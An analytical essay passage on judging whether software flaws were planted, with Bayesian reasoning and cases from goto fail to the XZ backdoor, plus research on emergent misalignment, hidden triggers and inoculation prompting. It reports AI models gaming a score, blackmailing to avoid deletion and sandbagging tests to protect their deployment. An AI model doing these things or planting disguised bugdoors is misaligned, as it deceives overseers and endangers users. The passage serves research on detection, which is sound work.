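Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if its behaviour changes once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, however the situation changes, and switches from its original policy whenever another is at least as good. In one test, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make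 the explosive, and named it, the model refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. Guaranteeing an outcome to test for intent can therefore also change how the model understands the situation.

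### Training on insecure code

One experiment suggests that the stated purpose of insecure code can affect how a model trained on it behaves outside programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

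The comparison with the educational version is important because both sets of examples taught the model to write vulnerable code, but the apparent reason for writing it differed. A natural reading is that training on unexplained flaws makes the model more like someone who would harm a user without telling them, and that training on flaws written for a class doesn't, because a teacher who writes such examples isn't that kind of person.

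*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that models trained with the educational explanation still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. Two models can therefore write similar numbers of flaws but behave quite differently elsewhere, so the number of flaws a model writes is a poor guide to whether it is broadly misaligned, at least after training of this kind.

The innocent explanation does not completely remove the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* tested the educational models with a background instruction that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity, and the models showed broad misalignment a small fraction of the time. They showed none under the default instruction, and the original model showed none under either instruction.

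*Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains this by saying that a model can fit its training data in two ways. It can shift its behaviour in general, or learn to behave differently in contexts that resemble the training examples. An innocent explanation reduces the general shift but may leave the context-specific one in place. The same applies to *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for or explains the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from this technique in production training, and notes that Anthropic has started using it for its Claude models. In the paper's own experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding reasoning traces to the training data cut misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1% when the test repeated the trigger exactly.

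The cues that bring the behaviour back are sometimes hard to guess. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that harmless instructions, and even instructions opposite to the one used in training, can trigger it. It finds that instructions recover the behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does.

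These results show that a model can acquire a hidden trigger without anyone planting it. An investigator who finds that a model misbehaves only in a certain context still has to ask whether a third party wanted that or whether it is a by-product of ordinary training.

Gupta and colleagues give reasons to treat the smaller figures with caution. When they scored identical answers with different automated judges and cut-off rules, the measured rate of emergent misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model, Llama3.1-8B, on harmless but unusual material. Its coherent answers counted as misaligned 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% of the time after training on scatological material. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect the scoring method, or just how unusual the training data is. This is less of a problem for Betley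 and colleagues' main comparison, because the educational examples also contained insecure code and did not produce the effect.

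## Why one suspicious bug rarely proves malice

An investigator who knows exactly what "deliberate" means may still have only one faulty piece of code to apply the word to. A short argument suggests that this is almost never enough to show that somebody planted the flaw:

1. Honest flaws are common.
2. Deliberate flaws are rare.
3. A good bugdoor resembles an honest flaw.
4. Therefore, finding a flaw that might be a bugdoor barely changes the odds that it is one.

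The reasoning is valid, but its strength depends on how rare deliberate flaws are and how closely they resemble accidental ones, and both are hard to measure.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a flaw was deliberate rather than honest, before anyone examines the particular case. They come from the base rate, the share of comparable flaws that are deliberate. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the flaw was deliberate, divided by its probability if the flaw was honest. The *posterior odds* are the odds after accounting for the evidence.

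Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 honest flaws of a certain kind for every deliberate one, so the prior odds that such a flaw is deliberate are 1 to 1,000. An investigator finds an ordinary-looking bug, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Honest programmers often make this mistake, and a saboteur who wanted to look honest would make it about as often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000.

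Now suppose the bug is in security-critical code, such as the routine that checks passwords. If only 5% of honest flaws are in such code but nearly all planted ones are, the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.05 = 20. The odds that the bug was planted rise to 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. The investigator has good reason to look further, but the flaw is still almost certainly a mistake.

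If the odds that a bug was deliberate start at 1 to 1,000, the evidence must be 1,000 times as likely with a deliberate bug as with an accidental one to reach even odds. Reaching a probability of 95% takes a ratio of 19,000. Few facts about a single bug are that telling. Several pieces of evidence together can be, because their ratios multiply if they are independent. Three independent findings with a ratio of 20 each would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 8 to 1 in favour of a deliberate act.

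An investigator can easily count the same fact twice in such a calculation. If the figure of 1 to 1,000 came only from flaws in password and encryption code, the prior odds already reflect the bug's location, and multiplying by 20 would count it again. The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. With a prior of 1 to 10, a ratio of 20 makes a deliberate act twice as likely as an honest mistake, but with a prior of 1 to 100,000, the odds are still only 1 to 5,000.

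### How rare deliberate flaws are

GitHub published two figures for 2020 that could each be taken as a base rate for malice. In its sample of advisories, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, which would give prior odds of about 1 to 5. But only 0.2% of the alerts it sent to developers did, which would give about 1 to 500. The figures differ because an advisory describes a vulnerability, while GitHub sends an alert to each project that depends on the vulnerable package, and most of the malicious packages had few users.

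Neither figure is a base rate for bugdoors, because most of the malicious cases were open malware, where the intent is as obvious as it is in a program that steals passwords. The vast majority came from npm, the main collection of ready-made JavaScript packages. GitHub describes attackers who hijack a maintainer's account, or who publish a harmful package under a name that people might type by mistake when looking for a popular package.

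Any successful bugdoor would be among the other 83% of the sample, about 430 of the 521 advisories. If there were one, the odds that an apparently honest flaw was deliberate would be about 1 to 430. If there were ten, the odds would be about 1 to 42. GitHub's count would be the same either way, so the true base rate is unknown.

Deliberate flaws are probably a small share of all software flaws, because anyone who writes software can make a mistake, while planting a flaw also takes a motive, access to the code and a willingness to risk discovery. Aitel has said that every serious hacking group he knows of has experimented with bugdoors. This suggests that the share isn't negligible, but it doesn't show how many of those experiments ended up in real products.

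The base rate also depends on who wrote the code. Maintainers of the Linux kernel re-reviewed earlier contributions from the University of Minnesota after learning that researchers there had submitted flawed changes on purpose. That discovery raised the prior odds that any flaw in the earlier contributions was deliberate.

### How common honest flaws are in AI-written code

Researchers have much better measurements of how often honest flaws occur, especially in code written by AI models. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models over four years. In the latest round, Veracode gave 11 new models 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the time, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Results varied a lot with the type of flaw. According to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), models failed 85%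 of the time to protect against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code.

Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and its tasks specifically test security. Rates in ordinary code are lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% contained at least one detectable weakness. *Securing AI-Generated Code* does not make clear whether that figure covers all the files or only those in Python, the language with the highest rates.

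*SWE-chat* (2026) studied the code that real users committed after working with coding agents. In 41% of cases, the agent had written more than 99% of the code. "Vibe-coded" changes, which people leave almost entirely to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes by humans alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that a human and an agent wrote together. These counts come from Semgrep, an automatic scanner, so they include false alarms and omit vulnerabilities it can't detect.

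Flaw rates can look much lower when measured per change, because a change to a program often has nothing to do with security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests (proposed changes that nobody commented on) and found that 98.53% did not change the project's total number of vulnerabilities. A change that fixes one flaw and adds another also leaves the total the same, so the share that introduced a flaw could be higher than the remaining 1.47%.

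The kind of flaw matters as much as the number, because features that look suspicious in a person's code may be ordinary in a model's. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. It was also more prone to unused constructs and hard-coded debugging, which an investigator might otherwise take for signs of a backdoor. If models often produce these features when no backdoor is intended, the likelihood ratio for finding them falls towards 1.

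A repeated flaw rarely proves malice either. A programmer who fixed a vulnerability and wrote the same one again a month later would look suspicious, but according to *PRECEPT* (2026), coding agents often fix a vulnerability and reintroduce the same type in a later session. Neither notes carried over between sessions nor published rules for secure coding reliably prevent this.

The fact that a flaw passed review also proves little about intent. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 pull requests by AI agents. These submissions introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, and projects merged many of the flawed ones.

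If a model writes four times as many honest flaws as a person and plants no more deliberate ones, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that a flaw is deliberate fall to 1 to 4,000. But nobody knows how many flaws a model plants, and all copies of a model share whatever motives it has, unlike a thousand separate programmers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a motive for sabotage, and that a model with such a motive would plant a tenth of its flaws. The chance that any one flaw is deliberate is then 1 in 1,000, as before. But if the company proves that one flaw was deliberate, the chance for each of the others rises to about 1 in 10. This is partly why researchers paid attention when certain trigger words in a request seemed to make DeepSeek-R1 write more insecure code.

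### Where a planted flaw has to go

A bugdoor only partly resembles an honest flaw. Unlike an accidental flaw, which can occur anywhere in a program and need not benefit anyone, a planted flaw has to be useful to somebody, and this limits where it can go and what it can do. An investigator can therefore ask who could have used the flaw and whether they could also have planted it.

A flaw's usefulness is weak evidence of malice, because every serious vulnerability is useful to someone. People also rarely investigate harmless bugs, so the flaws that attract suspicion have already been selected for being dangerous. The likelihood ratio is well above 1 only if the flaw suits a particular party much better than a random vulnerability would. Two famous bugs from early 2014 show how hard this is to judge.

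### Apple's "goto fail"

In February 2014, Apple released an urgent security update for iPhones and iPads. Adam Langley, who worked on the Chromium browser, explained the flaw in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), using source code that Apple publishes. The program was supposed to verify a website's signature in several steps. After each step, the instruction "goto fail" made the program jump to the end if the step had failed. In one place the instruction appeared twice. The second copy had no condition attached, so the program always jumped to the end there without finishing the signature check. Since no step had failed up to then, it reported success. An attacker positioned between the user and a website could pose as the website and read the traffic.

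People began to suspect that this flaw was deliberate because of a coincidence in timing. Gruber (2014), who writes about Apple, confirmed that the flaw was absent from version 5.1.1 of the iPhone's software and present in version 6.0, which came out in September 2012. A leaked slide about PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme, gave October 2012 as the date Apple was "added". Gruber admitted that these facts proved nothing, but thought that "the shoe fits".

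A rough calculation supports his caution. Apple released about one major version a year. If an honest mistake was equally likely to enter any of five versions, it had a one in five chance of entering this one. The likelihood ratio for the timing is then at most 5, which would raise odds of 1 to 1,000 only to 1 to 200. Even a ratio of 5 is too high, because the timing also fits an honest mistake that the NSA quickly found. Gruber pointed out that the agency could have run automatic tests with fake certificates on every new release. Fortune (2014) reported that he listed five possibilities, ranging from the NSA not knowing about the flaw to Apple adding it with the agency's help. He leaned towards the middle one, that the NSA knew about the flaw and exploited it, which doesn't require anyone to have planted it. Apple denied being complicit.

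Security experts disagreed about whether the extra line looked deliberate. Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, called it subtle and easy for one person to add. He had "no idea" whether it was deliberate, but wrote that if he wanted to do something like this, he would do it exactly this way. That remark concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing such a line if someone planted it. He also found it easy to imagine the line getting there by mistake, which concerns the denominator, so his view is compatible with a ratio near 1.

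In *Goto Fail* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin argued that the flaw was not subtle, because two such instructions in a row never make sense and would stand out to any programmer who read them. He showed a paragraph printed twice in an old paperback to illustrate how text gets duplicated by accident, and added that a spy agency would hardly choose a file that Apple publishes. On this view, an accident is more likely to produce such a line than a competent saboteur is, so the ratio is below 1. Langley also believed it was a mistake. He found that two common compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, gave no warning about the unreachable code even with the "all warnings" setting on.

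Bellovin did see one suspicious feature. The flaw affected only connections that used *forward secrecy*, a kind of encryption that protects traffic even from someone who has stolen the website's long-term key. An intelligence agency that had collected stolen keys would want a way around forward secrecy. Langley's analysis weakens this point a little, because an attacker could choose which kind of connection the victim's device used, so the flaw was not limited to connections that would have used forward secrecy anyway.

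In *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014), Bellovin asked who the attacker would have been if the flaw had been planted. He ruled out the NSA. Tampering with Apple's code is difficult, and Apple would close off the route if it discovered the attack, so a first-rate agency would not waste its access on such a visible flaw. Exploiting the flaw meant intercepting and re-encrypting all the victim's traffic, which is easiest on a local network such as an internet café's. He concluded that the culprit would have been a moderately capable government pursuing a few people. He called this highly speculative, and it is, but it shows how considering who could have used a flaw reduces the number of plausible suspects. Anyone who claims the NSA planted this one has to explain why it chose such a clumsy flaw.

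Slate (2014) was just as overconfident in the other direction, telling readers that the flaw was not an NSA backdoor and that they could relax. One of its reasons was that Apple fixed phones before Macs, when it could have fixed both together if it had known about a backdoor. At most, this is evidence that Apple itself was not involved, and a rogue employee could still have planted the flaw. Bellovin's more ordinary explanation for the delay was that the two systems run different applications and need separate tests.

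These writers established how the flaw worked and which versions had it, but not how the line got into the code. Schneier noted that if Apple kept good records, it could trace the line to the login that added it and would soon know whether this was an error. Nobody outside the company could do that, so Bellovin could conclude only that it was "a serious bug of unknown etiology".

### Heartbleed

For Heartbleed, the records were public from the start. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, the cryptographic library from the Debian case. A new feature let one computer send another a short message, along with a number stating its length, and get the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the message's actual length. Anyone who gave too large a number also received whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the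 server's secret keys.

The project's logs showed that Robin Seggelmann, a German developer, had written the code. *Heartbleed coder* (Kobie, 2014) dates the change to New Year's Eve 2011. The date is of little use in judging whether the flaw was deliberate, because a saboteur might pick a day when nobody was paying attention, but people working on New Year's Eve are also more likely to make mistakes.

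Seggelmann denied that the flaw was deliberate. In *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*, he told Grubb that he had forgotten to validate a variable containing a length, and that the reviewer apparently hadn't noticed either. He understood why people found it "tempting" to suspect him after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, but said he had fixed other bugs in OpenSSL and had no connection with any agency. Deutsche Telekom, his employer by then, published a similar account that didn't name him, adding that he had worked on the feature as part of a research project at the University of Münster.

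Seggelmann's denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a guilty developer would have denied it too. His record of fixing bugs is slightly better evidence of innocence, though a patient saboteur would also want a good record. The research project is stronger evidence, because outsiders could check it and it gives the code an ordinary reason to exist. Deliberate bugs are also rare, and this type of mistake is very common, so an accident is by far the most likely explanation. None of this proves that Seggelmann was honest, but an honest programmer usually can't prove that, which is a good reason not to demand it of him.

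A separate dispute concerned whether anybody had known about the flaw before its public disclosure. New Hampshire Public Radio's *NSA Denies It Knew About Heartbleed Bug Before It Was Made Public* (2014) covered the NSA's response to a Bloomberg report, based on two unnamed people, that the agency had known about the flaw and used it to gather intelligence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reproduced the official statements, which are unusually flat denials. The NSA said it had been unaware of the flaw until it was made public, and the Director of National Intelligence said the same of the whole federal government.

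There were also two reports of attacks before the flaw was disclosed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that one was possibly a false positive caused by a scanning program, but thought the other "much more troubling". Seggelmann thought intelligence agencies might have been using the flaw. Even proof of this would not have shown that he planted it, because an agency that searches for flaws will also find accidental ones.

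### Alarming behaviour with innocent explanations

People who investigate AI models have run into the same difficulty with behaviour other than bugs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model did something alarming and someone later found an explanation that the essay considers benign.

In the first, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. It had a set of problems for checking its progress, and it often cheated by building those problems into the prompt. It stopped when the test required it to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay concludes that the model had shown poor judgement and had not been trying to game the score. That is plausible, but a model that was gaming the score might also stop once it had to report on itself.

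In the second, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the instruction caused most of the behaviour. It doesn't explain the remaining 18%, and a model that needs such an instruction to commit blackmail may still do so knowingly.

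The third concerned *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. DeepSeek-R1 took a mathematics test whose documentation described what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. It often did badly on purpose, apparently because it read the documentation as an instruction to do so and was trying to obey.

The essay says its list is meant to drive home the point that alarming behaviour often has benign causes. Its ten cases were therefore chosen because they had such causes, and at least two come from its authors' own experiments. Estimating how often alarming behaviour is innocent would require all the cases that anyone had investigated, including those with worse explanations and those that nobody could explain. So the list can't establish the essay's claim that investigations in the literature have largely turned up benign causes. It does show that innocent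 explanations are possible in a variety of settings, which is enough to rule out inferring bad intent from a bad action alone.

Some researchers think that people are already too quick to conclude that "the model is confused". The best argument for this appears in the comments on Aditya and Gerson's investigation of why models misbehave. Aditya and Gerson had written that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained sandbagging by both R1 and OpenAI's o3, because two changes to the test, meant to remove the confusing parts without telling the model to do its best, eliminated the sandbagging. A researcher who had helped to test o3 for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* objected that there is almost always *some* change that makes a bad behaviour disappear. He said that such a result would not reassure him if a company caught a model sandbagging in real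 use.

In terms of likelihood ratios, his complaint is that the behaviour might well disappear whether or not the model was confused, so its disappearance is weak evidence either way. He preferred a test that varied the consequences of a high score. o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or meant that developers would erase some of its knowledge, but not when it had various other consequences. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the prompt had told the model its deployment was being considered, so only a threat to deployment would contradict the prompt and cause confusion. He then produced results from prompts without that wording, and in many of them o3 still sandbagged when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but not for the other consequences.

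The investigators accepted that this answered their objection and said they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They had examined o3 less carefully than R1, and they remained confident about R1. They also reasonably defended their method by pointing out that they had designed the two changes for R1 and tried them on o3 only once, instead of searching for changes that worked.

The critic argued only that the consequences explained some of o3's sandbagging, and he agreed that people should be as careful about calling a model misaligned as about calling it confused. But he expected the excuse of confusion to become more of a problem, because reasoning models are good at persuading themselves that a user wanted whatever they were going to do anyway. If he is right, a reasoning trace full of apparent confusion will be weaker evidence of innocence than it looks, because a model with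 a bad motive might produce one too.

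## Evidence that a particular flaw was planted

Sometimes a single flaw comes with enough evidence to show that somebody planted it. Such *incriminating evidence* is much more probable if the flaw was deliberate than if it was an honest mistake, so under Bayes' rule it can overcome long odds against malice. Investigators can test the evidence by asking how often the best innocent explanation would lead to what they found.

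Investigators have found evidence of intent in how a change got into the code, in a structure too unlikely to be accidental, in several changes that matter only in combination, and in how people behaved around the code.

### How a change arrived: Linux, 2003

Nobody outside Apple could see how the extra "goto fail" line got into its code. In 2003, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, could see much more about how changes entered theirs. They kept the master copy of their source code in a system called BitKeeper. Because some developers disliked BitKeeper, the project also offered a clone through another system, CVS. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that every change to the master copy carried a pointer to the record of its approval.

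On 5 November, McVoy (2003) told the kernel developers in *BK2CVS problem* that somebody had changed the CVS copy directly. His company, BitMover, produced that copy and compared it every night with its own. The comparison had flagged one file, whose log contained three extra entries from the previous afternoon, all without the usual pointer. The first added two lines of code. About 20 minutes later, the second removed 58 lines, and the third added 58 lines with a note that the author had worked on the wrong file. All three entries were under the username of David Miller, a kernel developer, who denied making them.

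McVoy wrote that the incident was not a big deal, but he had not yet noticed what the two lines did. When he posted them, other developers saw that they would let an ordinary user take over the machine. The lines looked like an error check in a function that programs call to wait for other programs. The check seemed to test whether the caller had set two particular options and was also "root", the administrator with full control of the machine, whose user number is 0. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value. The test for root used only one, so it made the user root instead of checking the user number.

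Typing one equals sign instead of two is a very common mistake in C, so the slip alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Other details of the code are more suspicious. With the slip corrected, the check would have set an error code only when the administrator used a harmless pair of options, and the next line would have overwritten that code, so the check would have had no effect. One developer also pointed to an extra pair of parentheses that stops the compiler from warning about a single equals sign, but this is weaker evidence because many programmers put parentheses around ordinary comparisons too.

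The way the code got in is much harder to explain as innocent. A reader of Freedom to Tinker suggested that a trusted developer, exhausted and facing a deadline, had skipped the approval process, which the reader had seen developers do many times elsewhere. But changes to the CVS copy did not flow back to the master, so the shortcut would have gained the developer nothing. He would also have had to use a colleague's name, then stay silent when McVoy publicly asked whoever was responsible to come forward. McVoy also said that the machine showed signs of an attempted break-in.

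An honest programmer would almost never produce that combination, but an intruder who couldn't reach the master copy might well. The route also makes the change harder to excuse as a slip, because someone who only wanted to add a pointless error check had no reason to insert it secretly.

The plan was odd in some ways. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said the change could not have reached an official release, because he read emailed changes to core files and the people who merged through BitKeeper didn't use the CVS copy. McVoy was less sure, since a developer working from that copy might have unknowingly submitted the lines with other changes. Another participant wondered why an intruder with this access had not written a backdoor that worked over a network. These points make the evidence somewhat less probable under sabotage, but it is so improbable under an honest mistake that the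 ratio of the two probabilities remains very high.

Freedom to Tinker says the change was "definitely an attempt" to insert a backdoor, and the public vulnerability record, CIRCL's *CVE-2003-1161 (GCVE-0-2003-1161)* (2005), also calls it a backdoor. Neither identifies a culprit. Freedom to Tinker says the NSA could have been responsible, but many others had the skill and the motive, and nobody will ever know who did it without a confession or an incriminating document.

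Thomas and Francillon cite this log as one that identified a backdoor's author, but the intruder had apparently used Miller's username. The three entries with that username also lacked the pointers. The missing pointers help to prove that somebody planted the flaw, but anyone who relied on the username would probably have accused an innocent man.

### A pattern that chance would not produce: GEA-1

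An outsider who has no change history has to look for evidence in the design itself. GEA-1 is a cipher that protected mobile internet traffic on GPRS, a data service for second-generation phones that came into wide use in the early 2000s. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) published the first public attacks on GEA-1 and its successor, GEA-2. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, but they found that it provides only about 40 bits of security. An attacker has to try about 2⁴⁰ possibilities instead of 2⁶⁴, roughly 17 million times fewer.

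The weakness comes from how GEA-1 loads its key. The cipher uses the key to fill three shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at a time while a simple rule supplies each new bit. It combines their outputs into a *keystream*, a random-looking sequence that hides the message. Two of the registers hold 64 bits in total, but this loading lets them start in only 2⁴⁰ of their 2⁶⁴ possible states. An attacker can make a table for the third register and then try every possible starting state of the other two. The attack needs 44.5 GiB of memory and as little as 65 bits of known keystream.

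The weakness comes from how the registers and the loading procedure interact, though neither looks wrong by itself. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* calls this interaction "highly unlikely to occur by chance". To test this, Beierle and colleagues generated about a million random designs of the same kind, and none came close to being as weak. When Ruhr University Bochum (2021) announced the results, Beierle compared the odds to getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row, which is about 1 in 200 trillion.

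A million trials can't measure a probability that small, so the lottery comparison must rest on extrapolation. Finding no case in a million shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. Even with that limit, the likelihood ratio is above 300,000 if a designer who wanted 40-bit security would almost certainly have produced such a pattern. That would raise the odds that the flaw was deliberate from 1 to 1,000 to more than 300 to 1.

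The best innocent explanation is that honest designers reuse familiar parts and follow simple rules rather than choosing at random, and a rule might create a regularity that random designs almost never show. Analysts who search a cipher for any weakness are also likely to find something that looks improbable afterwards. Both objections are reasonable in general but less convincing for GEA-1, because its reduced strength is 40 bits, a common limit for exported encryption in the 1990s. Beierle and colleagues also found no such weakness in its successor, GEA-2. They could still break GEA-2, but the attack took about 2⁴⁵ evaluations and 1,600 bytes of known keystream, an amount much harder to obtain. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, are slightly more cautious and write that the designers "presumably" hid the weakness intentionally.

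Later statements about export rules support the view that the flaw was deliberate. The original requirements were for a cipher that could be exported under the restrictions of the time. After the attack became public, ETSI, the European standards organisation responsible for the cipher, said it had followed export regulations that limited GEA-1's strength. This is close to an admission, but it came from an institution more than two decades after the cipher was designed, and ETSI did not name whoever chose the registers.

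It also suggests a motive other than spying. The designers may have weakened the cipher because they could not legally sell it abroad otherwise. The weakness is still a backdoor because, unlike the short key of the Data Encryption Standard, it was hidden. GEA-1's users saw a 64-bit key and had no reason to think it gave only 40 bits of security. Mathematical evidence of this sort can show that a weakness was designed, but it reveals little about who designed it or why.

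According to the announcement from Ruhr University Bochum, ETSI decided that smartphones should no longer support GEA-2 either. GEA-2 showed no sign of sabotage, but it can be broken, so it needs replacing whatever its designers intended.

### Changes that matter only together: Juniper

In December 2015, the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies used these firewalls for virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic between offices. One unauthorised change replaced one of the two constants in the random number generator Dual EC. An intruder who chose the new constant could have known its secret relation to the other constant and used that relation to decrypt customers' traffic.

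Juniper said in 2013 that the known problem with Dual EC did not affect its products, because ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant instead of the standard one and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* and found that the output never went through the second generator. They traced the exposure to a group of changes that Juniper shipped in a single release in 2008. Several of these changes involved *nonces*, random values that two devices send each other unencrypted when they set up an encrypted connection.

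| Change in the 2008 release | How it helped an eavesdropper | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenOS began to use Dual EC | Whoever knew the secret relation could predict its output | Dual EC was an official US standard |
| Two routines shared a counter, so ScreenOS skipped the second generator | Raw Dual EC output left the device | Reusing a variable by mistake is a common error |
| ScreenOS refreshed the second generator on every request instead of occasionally | The skip happened every time | Frequent refreshing looks like extra caution |
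| Nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32 | Each nonce revealed enough output to work out the generator's internal state | Longer random values look safer |
| ScreenOS prepared nonces in advance | The public nonce usually came before the secret key for the same connection, so the key could be predicted from it | Preparing values early saves time |

A reviewer who saw any one of these changes alone would have had little reason to object, and might have welcomed some of them. Together they let a passive eavesdropper decrypt a connection. With the old 20-byte nonces, for example, an eavesdropper would have seen too little of the output for a practical attack.

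The five changes probably weren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate how unlikely the combination was. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a given release, multiplying would give a 1 in 100,000 chance of all five appearing together. But a team that adds a new random number generator has to rewrite the code around it, and is likely to change how often it refreshes and where its output goes. A major release also contains many other changes, and the analysts naturally listed those that helped an attacker. The five changes may still be much more likely if someone planted the flaw than if it was an accident, but nobody has the data to calculate how much more.

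Checkoway and colleagues concluded that, contrary to Juniper's public statements, ScreenOS had been vulnerable since 2008 to whoever chose the constant. They demonstrated this by installing their own constant on a real device and decrypting its connections. They attributed the failure of Juniper's safeguards to apparent flaws, and did not claim to know whether anybody had intended the 2008 changes. If Juniper chose its original constant at random and kept no secret, nobody could have exploited those changes at the time.

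The replacement of the constant in 2012, which Juniper itself called unauthorised, is easier to judge. Swapping one random-looking constant for another does nothing useful for customers, but gives great power to whoever knows the secret behind the new one. This is strong evidence that somebody planted a backdoor in 2012, but much weaker evidence that the 2008 changes were meant to make the product vulnerable. Whoever swapped the constant must have known that the product was exploitable, but they could have learned this by studying software that others had made vulnerable by accident.

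### Conduct around the code: XZ

The keyed backdoor found in XZ in 2024 was plainly deliberate. How people behaved around the code is still worth studying, because an investigator would have had to rely on that evidence if the planter had used an ordinary-looking bug instead.

Lins and colleagues reconstructed the campaign within weeks of its discovery. In 2021, an account called "Jia Tan", presumably a pseudonym, began contributing improvements to XZ Utils, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. In April 2022, another account, "Jigar Kumar", complained about slow releases and pressured Collin. Collin replied that he was in touch with Jia Tan, who would have a bigger role. By December, Jia Tan seems to have had permission to merge changes alone.

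In March 2023, Jia Tan became the project's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for automatically testing open-source software. A third account, "Hans Jansen", then contributed a feature that the backdoor would later need. OSS-Fuzz couldn't test code that used it, so Jia Tan asked for the feature to be switched off during testing. An automatic check identified Jia Tan as a maintainer and labelled the request ready to merge, and it was soon accepted.

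In February 2024, Jia Tan added two test files containing the disguised backdoor and released a new version the next day. The script that unpacked the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where people usually read the code. Hans Jansen then pressed Debian and other Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

Almost every step has an ordinary explanation. Users often complain about slow releases, and an overworked volunteer has good reason to accept help. The testing service really was incompatible with the new feature. Developers need corrupted files to test that a compression program handles them properly, and release archives often contain build scripts that aren't in the repository. Before anyone found the hidden code, any of this was probably only modest evidence of a planted flaw, because many honest projects have eager newcomers and impatient users.

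The discovery of the hidden code made the earlier behaviour much more incriminating. An honest project would rarely have all of a contributor who added the feature a backdoor needed, a maintainer who switched it off in testing, and a release script that differed from the public code in just the way the backdoor required. The preparations had begun the year before, so it is also unlikely that somebody hijacked an innocent Jia Tan's account at the last moment.

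Conduct can thus connect a flaw to an account much more firmly than the Linux log did, but it still doesn't identify who was behind the account. Jia Tan may have been one person or a team, and the same people may have run the other two accounts. Jigar Kumar could also have been a real user annoyed about the wait, although the timing makes this seem doubtful.

The same account also made a change that looks much more like a bugdoor. In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a function for printing text in libarchive, a separate program for handling archive files, with a less safe version. The maintainers merged the change without noticing anything suspicious. Lins and colleagues call this the account's first suspicious change, but say it is uncertain whether it was related to the XZ backdoor. Jia Tan's later actions greatly raise the prior odds that the change was deliberate. But an honest contributor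 could have made the same change, and even an attacker has to do a lot of honest work to build trust. It can therefore be impossible to determine whether a particular weakness was deliberate, even when its author is known to have planted a backdoor elsewhere.

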